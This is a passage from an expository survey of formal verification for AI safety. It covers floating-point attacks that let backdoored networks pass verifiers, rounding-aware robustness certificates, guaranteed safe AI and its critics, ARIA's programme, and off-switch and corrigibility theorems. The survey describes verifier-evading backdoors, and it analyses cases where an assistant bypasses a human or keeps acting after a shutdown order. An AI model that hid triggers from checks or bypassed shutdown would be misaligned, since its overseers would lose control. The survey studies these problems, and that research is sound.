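For an ordinary network the product is usually far too large to be useful, so developers train networks specially to keep it small. In an example from *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary network's margin dropped from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from one photograph. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified distance of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

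The product is an upper limit that the network may never reach, so the certifier sometimes fails to certify robust inputs. *Complete* verifiers avoid this by always either proving robustness or finding a counterexample, but this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the verifiers become very slow as networks grow.

### Early attacks on verifiers

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With the 64-bit format, adding 2,020 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the format cannot hold all the digits of the sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 2,020 gives 2,020. The result of a long calculation can therefore depend on the order of the additions, which varies between processors and software libraries.

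Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding to mislead MIPVerify, a leading complete verifier. They designed a small network that assigned some inputs to a different class, and MIPVerify reported that no such inputs existed. It made the same mistake with all three optimisation programs they used for its calculations, at every setting they tried. They also hid such a network inside an existing digit classifier. The combined network passed verification just as the original had, but anyone who knew the trigger could make it behave arbitrarily.

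A very small change to the weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected other attacks to be possible. Nearly all verifiers checked an ideal network with exact arithmetic. The researchers thought verifiers should instead check the network as a computer runs it, with rounding and with the additions in any order.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes an attack that doesn't need a specially designed network. Jia and Rinard trained two image classifiers to be robust and looked for images on which the verifier MIPVerify could only just certify them. They then tested these results by running the same network in five ways available in PyTorch. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest and least precise method accounted for 32 of the 82.

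CROWN, an incomplete verifier, did better in this test. It had certified 29 of 32 original digit images but certified none of the borderline versions, so its conservative method left a margin for rounding error. That margin failed when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights as well as its input. They warned against relying on informal safety margins, such as verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody had proved how large the margin needed to be. They suggested that developers of verifiers state exactly which implementations their results cover.

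In 2025 Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity extended the attack. Murray describes their networks as having backdoors that respond to the computing environment instead of the input. The order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic can trigger the harmful behaviour. Szász and colleagues distinguish *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the outputs of the ideal network, from *practical soundness*, which concerns the outputs of the deployed one. A verifier can be theoretically sound because it tracks its own rounding errors, yet still be wrong about a network that rounds differently. They proved that their networks mislead every theoretically sound verifier they knew of.

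### A verified certifier and its counterexamples

Lipschitz certification seemed well suited to withstand these problems because it is cautious and simple enough to verify. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written in Dafny, a language with built-in tools for proving that code meets its specification.

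Tobler and colleagues had good reason to want a proof, since they found three flaws in an earlier, unverified certifier. In one test, it reported that a digit classifier was both correct and robust at a distance of 1.58 on 98.42% of 10,000 images, but they found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another flaw made it certify any output in which all the scores were equal, although a tie is the least stable result possible. The third flaw was rounding in the certifier's own calculations, which could produce a Lipschitz constant of zero and make a network appear robust to any change.

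The Dafny certifier avoids the third flaw by calculating with exact fractions. However, its specification describes the network as a function on real numbers, so the proof covers the certifier's code but not the rounding in the network itself. Tobler and colleagues acknowledged that some floating-point problems remained.

Murray, one of the three, then looked for certificates that fail when the network runs in floating point. The first search used three image classifiers that nobody had tampered with, and could vary both the input and the distance. It produced 30 false certificates for each classifier in each of three number formats. A second search, closer to normal use, started from the standard test images and kept to the standard distances. It found no false certificates for the same three classifiers.

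The result changed when Murray gave the networks adversarially chosen weights:

| Images | Distance ε | Certificates refuted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.141 | 370 |

The certifier had approved 9,549 images for the altered MNIST network, so the search refuted about one certificate in 400. Each counterexample is an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, and Murray confirmed with exact arithmetic that it lies within the certified distance. The search can miss counterexamples, so more certificates may be false.

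For developers who train their own networks, these experiments suggest that rounding is a small risk, although a failed search doesn't prove there is none. The risk is greater for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on the certifier to check it. It depends largely on whether an attacker can choose what the proof is about, as with Fiat–Shamir proofs about programs.

### Adding rounding to the check

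Murray's theorem keeps the Lipschitz check and subtracts an allowance for rounding. Write m(x) for the margin in exact arithmetic and m̂(x) for the margin the deployed network actually produces. Let Eₓ be an upper bound on the difference between them at the original input x, and let E_ball be an upper bound that holds at every input within distance ε. For any such input x′:

1. m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball, by the bound on rounding near x.
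2. m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L · ε, by the Lipschitz constant.
3. m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − Eₓ, by the bound on rounding at x.

Together these give

m̂(x′) ≥ m̂(x) − L · ε − Eₓ − E_ball.

If the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, the deployed network gives x′ the same prediction as x. In the earlier example, the margin was 2.0 and could fall by 1.5, leaving 0.5 to spare. The certificate still holds if the two rounding terms total 0.2, but not if they total 0.6.

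The argument needs exact arithmetic as an intermediate step because the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Its output changes in small jumps, so a tiny change in the input can shift the output by a whole rounding step.

To calculate the rounding terms, the certifier follows the error through the network. If D₁, D₂ and so on are bounds on the error after each layer, then

Dₖ = αₖ · Dₖ₋₁ + βₖ, with D₀ = 0.

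Here αₖ is the most that layer k can magnify incoming error, and βₖ is the new rounding error it adds. If every layer doubles the incoming error and adds one millionth, the error is at most 1, 3 and 7 millionths after the first three layers, and about a thousandth after ten. Larger numbers in the network produce larger rounding errors, so βₖ also depends on the size of the input.

A number too large for the format would make these bounds meaningless, so the certifier checks each layer for overflow before calculating that layer's error. The check uses the previous layer's error bound, so the certifier does both calculations one layer at a time.

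This is a soundness theorem in the sense used in cryptography, with the exact network as the abstract model and the floating-point network as the concrete one, but its guarantee is simpler than most cryptographic ones. It allows no probability of failure and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power, because it covers every representable input within the given distance. The certifier can also calculate every term as a number, so users do not have to interpret an asymptotic statement.

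### Conditions on the deployed network

The theorem applies only if the computer rounds as the model describes. Each operation must follow the IEEE 754 floating-point standard and round to the nearest number the format can represent. The weights and biases must be finite numbers in the format used for deployment, and steps such as ReLU must not introduce rounding.

TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, does not always meet these conditions. It replaces extremely small numbers with zero in the 32-bit and 64-bit formats, and Murray found no supported way to turn this off. Murray therefore ran the experiments with other software and tested that it followed the standard. An appendix extends the theorem to TensorFlow's behaviour by slightly enlarging the error terms, but no proof assistant has checked that extension.

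The error bounds hold for any order of addition, although the machine-checked proof assumes a specific order. The bounds do not yet cover processors that merge several operations into one, or AI chips with special low-precision arithmetic. Szász and colleagues' attacks show why these details matter.

The Lipschitz constant must also be a true upper bound. Brau and colleagues point out that the power method, a common way to estimate how much a layer stretches distances, approaches the answer from below. Stopping it early gives a value that is too small, which makes the certified distance too large. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches from above, and adds a bound on its rounding errors. For the CIFAR-10 network this takes about 20 seconds, while the Dafny certifier, which uses exact fractions, takes tens of hours.

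### The cost in lost certificates

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that the two searches found. For the networks with adversarially chosen weights, it certified nothing at the standard distances. It therefore rejected all 9,549 certificates for the altered MNIST network, although the search had shown only 24 of them to be false.

The penalty was usually much lower for normally trained networks, which ran in the 32-bit format. The last column of the table uses measurements explained below.

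| Data | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes of characters | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

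On CIFAR-10, the allowance for rounding removed more than half of the certificates. The network for 62 classes of characters has the same hidden layers but lost only about one percentage point, so network size was not the reason. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, which makes the rounding errors larger, and the standard distance is smaller. On average, the allowance for rounding was slightly larger than the allowance for changes to the image.

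Developers can recover some of the lost certificates before deployment by also running the network on the same input in the 64-bit format, where rounding errors are tiny. The difference between the two outputs, plus a bound on the error of the 64-bit run, limits the error of the 32-bit run at that input. This limit is usually much tighter than the worst-case bound. The 64-bit run also shows how large the numbers inside the network get, which tightens the bound for nearby inputs.

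The floating-point format matters more than any of these refinements. The certifier lost no certificates when it accounted for rounding in the 64-bit format, but it could not certify a single input in the 16-bit format. Each 16-bit operation can introduce a relative error of about 1 in 2,000, and the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds up 3,072 products for each of its outputs. This is a serious limitation because AI hardware often uses low-precision formats to save time and memory.

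An earlier verifier, GPUPoly, also accounts for rounding in the network. It adds an allowance to every multiplication in its analysis, and these allowances build up quickly. In its 32-bit configuration, GPUPoly verified 90.46% of the MNIST images but at most 0.02% in each of the other four image collections. Murray's certifier, with measurements, certified correct predictions for 27.52% to 95.31% of images, depending on which of the same five collections was tested. It did so for a larger set of possible changes to each image, and was more than ten times faster than GPUPoly's standard 64-bit configuration.

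### What remains unverified

The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, has checked all the numbered results in Murray's paper. The proof assumes ten facts about the spectral norm, which measures how much a matrix can stretch a distance. One is that such a norm exists, and the others are standard textbook properties. The proof also relies on six axioms from Rocq's library.

The machine-checked proof covers the theorem but not the certifier itself, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray tested the part that ignores rounding against the verified Dafny certifier, and the results matched exactly for the three image classifiers. The part that handles rounding has no verified program to compare with, so Murray relied on careful auditing. Users must also trust Python, its library for exact fractions, and the evidence that their own software and hardware round as the theorem assumes.

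Murray suggests generating the certifier directly from the Rocq proof, so that the proof would cover the program too, but has not yet done so.

### Stable predictions and safe conduct

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues put it, a network that is confidently wrong about an input will remain wrong throughout the certified distance. Certified but wrong predictions are common in Murray's results. On the particle physics data, the certifier approved 81.62% of predictions with measurements, but only 61.97% were both certified and correct, so almost a quarter of the certified predictions were wrong.

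The certified changes are also very small. The standard distance for CIFAR-10, spread evenly over an image, is less than one brightness level per colour value. Turning the camera slightly would usually change the image far more. Researchers have extended Lipschitz certificates to text by counting edits instead of measuring distances, but a paraphrase with the same meaning can be many edits away from the original.

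These methods also don't carry over easily to the AI systems that cause the most concern. Modern language models are transformers, a type of network built around a layer called attention. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because there is no limit to how sharply its output can change in response to a change in its input. Modified versions have one, but Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of older image networks.

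Rounding is easier to handle than most differences between a model and reality. A published standard limits the error in each arithmetic operation, and "the same prediction within distance ε" is a complete specification. An AI system that writes software or manages a company's accounts can do harm without any rounding error or tampered input, and no standard describes how the people and computers around it will respond.

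## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a world model

To prove what an AI system will do outside the computer, researchers need a mathematical description of the world it acts in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building such descriptions and proving AI systems safe relative to them. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They want the most powerful AI systems to meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and do not think testing alone can show that a system meets them. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months on it.

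The framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks the AI system against the specification within the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

The verifier can check a single output, such as a plan or a piece of code, instead of analysing the network that produced it. The framework could therefore in principle cover networks far too large for the methods used on image classifiers.

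### What the certificate proves

In the formal definition, a *policy* π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that value. In the strict case, the certificate is a proof of a statement such as

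ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.1.

Suppose an AI system runs a water plant, and ψ is the highest probability of an outage within 30 days that the world model m allows. For the system's policy, m gives only a range for the risk on any day, from 0.1% to 0.3%. The verifier must use the top of that range, so it calculates 1 − 0.997³⁰, or about 8.6%, and can certify a limit of 10%. If the true daily risk is 0.4%, the probability of an outage within 30 days is about 11.3%, which exceeds the limit even though the certificate is still a correct proof about m.

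This error is an example of the *model gap*, the difference between the world model and the real environment. The specification can also differ from what people want, which is called a *requirement gap*. For example, the plant might keep the water flowing, as specified, when the water is unfit to drink.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI addresses the model gap by requiring the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to allow for more than will really happen. As with the conditions of a soundness theorem in cryptography, somebody must show that these requirements hold for the concrete system. The certificate cannot show this, because the verifier works only with π and m.

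### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if researchers managed to build it. The levels for world models are:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
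| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |

One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that use the AI system's internal states to look for failures. A level 6 verifier would cover every input if it ran forever. With a level 8 verifier, we also know how much remains unchecked after a finite time. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, and this bound is certain to be correct within the world model. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees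 need level 8 or higher.

Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Much less ambitious specifications are already hard to write. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires a detailed world model, because the harm depends on the person and the situation. One could instead specify that it never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable AI system optimises for it.

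### Allowing for error in the world model

The main protection against error is *over-approximation*, where the world model allows more behaviour than the real world would produce. For example, a robot's world model can include every path a nearby person might take, rather than predict which one they will take. The verifier must then prove that the robot is safe on all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour because they doubt that any model of it could be both accurate and understandable.

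Sets of probability distributions serve a similar purpose. When there is good evidence about the odds, the world model can use ordinary probabilities. Without such evidence, it can include several distributions with none marked as the right one, as with the range of daily risks at the water plant.

The paper calculates how the remaining error in the world model weakens the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the world model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A controller that acts once a second for a day would need ε below about one in 8.6 million for the bound to reach 99%.

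The calculation gives no way to establish ε, and more refined theorems about world-model error also need some measure of that error to start from. An error rate measured in ordinary use may be too low, because an AI system that searches for plans with good results in the world model may end up choosing the plans that the world model gets wrong.

The last protection is a monitor that compares events after deployment with the world model's predictions. If they disagree, a trusted backup takes over. The backup must suit the task, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, has described an arrangement that makes the proof easier. The verifier only has to prove that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than that the main controller is safe indefinitely. That proof also relies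 on the world model, and the monitor helps only if an error in that model affects something the monitor measures while there is still time to act.

### "The only path"

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro 2023), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, made stronger claims. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that powerful hardware should run only *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Other dangerous equipment would need proofs too. Even if terrorists used an AI system to plan an attack with a virus, DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to discover useful algorithms and then turn them into ordinary code that a machine can verify, so most deployed programs would not be neural networks. AI could write the code and the proof but not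 the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines.

Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because however intelligent an AI system is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". Their argument that no other path exists starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that since computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a powerful AI system may find it.

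This is correct for a fully described program, although the proof might be too long for anyone to find. It does not hold for a machine in the physical world. If no proof exists, the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, but that world need not be ours. A proof applies to our world only if the axioms are true there. An attacker can therefore succeed without doing anything the proof rules out, as in the attack on the ElGamal version of the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol.

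Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this difficulty in their list of open problems. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but that researchers still have to bound the approximation errors and work out what those errors mean for the system's behaviour.

They are more confident about specifications. They consider it quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and they cite SSH as a basic program in which people keep finding embarrassing flaws. But parts of SSH already had security proofs when they wrote this, and the Terrapin attack succeeded despite them later the same year.

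### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, not about the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander's software to fail, but this did not guarantee a landing. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

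Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up more than a million petabytes.

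Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells, which researchers would have to infer cautiously from data. Dickson complains that the paper takes the problem no further.

Ammann replies that only an exact prediction requires a full simulation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and show that none would let the virus in. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but Ammann considers that acceptable in an over-approximation.

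This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it covers only one way a DNA sequence can do harm. Dickson had mentioned another, which is using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into human cells. A list of possible harms can be incomplete, just like a list of rules for a symbolic attacker.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, is even more sceptical. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said that Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for DNA machines would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues include a modest version among their easy first applications, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The same paper also describes a system that would reject any sequence someone could use to produce a pathogen,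 toxic chemical or other harmful substance. The critics' objections are much stronger against the second version.

Self-driving cars show how a guarantee about the physical world can narrow. Dickson notes that despite heavy investment, no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* instead describes what a set of driving rules called RSS can guarantee. If other drivers and pedestrians obey the law and nothing freakish happens, such as a lightning strike, a car that follows the rules will cause an accident only if its sensors are wrong. This guarantee covers only crashes the car causes, and it assumes that the sensors are correct. Engineers can learn from it where the remaining danger lies, but passengers also care about crashes that others cause.

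### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that with this framework "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each one would or would not occur.

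Dalrymple and colleagues had already considered a similar objection. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. The first SSH proof supports this, since its written model made the omissions easier to find. But threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit, so their argument justifies writing a world model more than it justifies calling the result guaranteed.

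They also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. They argue that if the world is predictable enough for that, it should be possible to build an accurate enough world model. This does not follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a certificate must cover everything that might happen under the policy. The attacker's knowledge might also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit.

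Hatfield-Dodds later called run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee about the world model if it is meant to detect errors in that model, but it is harder to reconcile with a guarantee in the ordinary sense of the word.

Another critic asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology or specify that an AI system will not exploit it. Ammann had already accepted that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend heavily on what individual people do. Ammann recommends it for areas with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not present it as a complete solution to the risks from AI.

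### The comparison with cryptography

Defenders of the framework also say that a guarantee does not require a completely accurate world model, and cite proofs in cryptography and proofs about aircraft controllers as examples.

Cryptography supports the guaranteed safe AI approach on one point. Cryptographers allow an attacker to run any efficient algorithm rather than trying to predict what it will do. This over-approximates the strategies real attackers might use. Bana and Comon-Lundh's method goes further by permitting everything its axioms do not forbid.

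However, cryptographers leave only the attacker's strategy open, so the model still has to be right about which messages the attacker can send and what the attacker can observe. The SSH models were wrong about this because they left out piecemeal delivery and early changes to the packet counters. Cryptographers can often fix such a problem by changing the system to fit the proof, as the designers of TLS 1.3 did with its packet numbers. The world model for an AI system may have to cover a city's pedestrians or the human immune system, which nobody can redesign in this way.

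Cryptographic proofs also depend on a few precise hardness assumptions, which many schemes share and specialists spend years trying to refute. Even so, the assumption behind SIDH was refuted after only eleven years. The world model for a supply chain would contain many more assumptions, most of them specific to one application, and far fewer people would have reason to test them.

The two fields also differ in how they can increase safety. If a cryptographic scheme is sound, longer keys can make the attacker's chance of success as small as desired. No similar setting makes a world model more accurate. Its designers can allow for more possibilities, but then fewer useful actions can be proved safe. If pedestrians in the world model may do anything, the verifier will not certify any moving car. Allowing for rounding error alone, which has published limits, eliminated more than half of the certificates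 from Murray's robustness certifier on one image collection.

Aircraft controllers are therefore the better precedent. Engineers can measure how an aircraft responds and restrict the conditions in which it flies. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people have built adequate world models by hand where the environment is known or controllable. This precedent gives little support to guarantees about AI systems that deal with the public or the whole economy.

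### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, had the chance to try the approach through a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its funding is £59 million, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what they do.

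ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning methods that the programme needed. It stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities that the money was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. This made a dedicated team seem much less valuable, and Dalrymple thought ARIA would probably select no one.

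Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. Ammann's new thesis for the programme, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), confirms that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track and moved the £18 million to open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. Ammann's second reason for the new direction is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as the first application.

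ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, which it had hoped would demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It now says that rapid progress has disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from an AI system that people can download and run without the gatekeeper.

These reasons do not include a failure of world models. The first-round projects continue, including one that interviewed more than 80 professionals and then built mathematical models of drug supply chains. The new thesis still includes sets of probabilities, run-time monitors and backup controllers, and Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools improve. But without the second round, researchers will have less evidence about whether the approach works outside software.

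Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because the world model consists mostly of programs and processors, which people designed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that if a program provably stays within its specified behaviour, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". This applies only to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to running code. The definition excludes attacks that rely on tricking employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, so it excludes attacks such as Hertzbleed. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

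The call also warns that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may miss real attacks, and the trusted parts of a system may depend on false assumptions. ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack the verified software for one week in every eight. It has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

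As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The proofs about Signal already follow this pattern. The thesis therefore assigns one part of the programme to helping people write and audit specifications. It also lists a problem Dickson had raised about DNA machines, of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in front of them and not another. Ammann expects zero-knowledge proofs and work on supply-chain security to help, but says researchers have yet to adapt them to the task.

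## Theorems about idealised agents and debaters

In the guaranteed safe AI framework, a verifier examines the rule a particular AI system uses to choose its actions. Other AI safety theorems assume that the system is an ideal reasoner, which always does whatever best serves its goal or plays a game as well as anyone could. Researchers have used this assumption to prove that some systems would let people switch them off, that many others would resist, and that two systems arguing against each other would tell the truth. Real training does not produce ideal reasoners, so the value of each theorem depends on how much of its conclusion still holds when the reasoner is less than ideal.

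### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the human would value the action.

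Suppose the robot believes that the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the human. Acting at once is worth (10 − 20)/2 = −5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the true value and makes no mistakes will allow the action only if it is worth +10, so letting the human decide is worth (10 + 0)/2 = 5 on average, which makes it the robot's best option.

The theorem generalises this example. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information about its own goal.

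Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability p. Waiting is then worth

[10(1 − p) − 20p] / 2 = 5 − 15p.

This reaches zero at p = 1/3. If the human errs more often than that, the robot prefers to switch itself off, which is inconvenient but safe. If the action is instead worth +20 or −10, acting at once is worth 5 and waiting is worth 10 − 15p. The limit is again 1/3, but the result is worse because beyond that limit the robot acts without permission.

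A robot that is certain of the action's value has even less reason to wait. If it knows the action is worth +10, any chance that the human will wrongly block the action is a reason to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not have an off switch.

Making the robot very uncertain doesn't solve the problem alone, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring and becomes too inefficient to be useful (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*). The game also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

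### False beliefs and private information

The theorem assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about what the human might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make this assumption false. In Carey's game, a course of action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one game out of ten, the robot has a sign error in its reward formula and calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

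The faulty system expects to gain either 2 or 54, both more than the safe alternative, which is worth 1. An order to shut down can change its beliefs about θ but not the formula, so it carries on. If θ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens in 5% of games, so these losses average 2.5 per game over all games, while the most the human can gain in a game is 2.

People want an off switch for cases where something else in the design has gone wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover many of those cases. In the simplest version of Carey's game, programming the system to obey every shutdown order makes the human's average result positive again. This fails if the system can avoid situations where it would receive the order. Carey argued that shutdown should depend on one small, verified module working correctly, not on all the system's beliefs being right.

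Correct beliefs and a perfectly rational human are still not enough if each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

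| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the human.

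Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. This matters because people worry most about shutting down AI systems that know much more than humans do. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) proved that, under four conditions, a system that learns human values will shut down when it should. One condition is that the system knows everything the human has observed, which is false in the file example.

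### Building obedience into the goal

The off-switch theorem applies only to a system that is already trying to do what the human wants, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a system is a difficult unsolved problem. Other researchers have therefore tried to make systems *corrigible*, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down even if their other goals are wrong. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proved that a safety layer can make very capable agents corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile universes". A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the safety features.

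Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the system five goals in order of importance: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Each goal has a score, and the system maximises the weighted total

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with the largest weight on waiting. U₁ is +1 if the system waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.

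The proof that an optimal system always waits is short. If a policy sometimes fails to wait, changing it to wait in those cases raises the first term by 2α₁ and lowers the other terms by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ in total, where B is the largest possible size of the task score. The weights are chosen so that the gain is larger than the loss, so the original policy was not optimal. Similar arguments cover lying and irreversible effects.

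This theorem is not far from its assumption, since it shows that a system that values waiting above everything else will wait. Nayebi therefore also considers systems that have learned the scores imperfectly and do not plan perfectly. For a single decision, the probability of a safety failure is at most

C · (planning error + 4 · scoring error),

where C depends on the weights. With B = 1 and weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, C can be as low as 7/3. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%.

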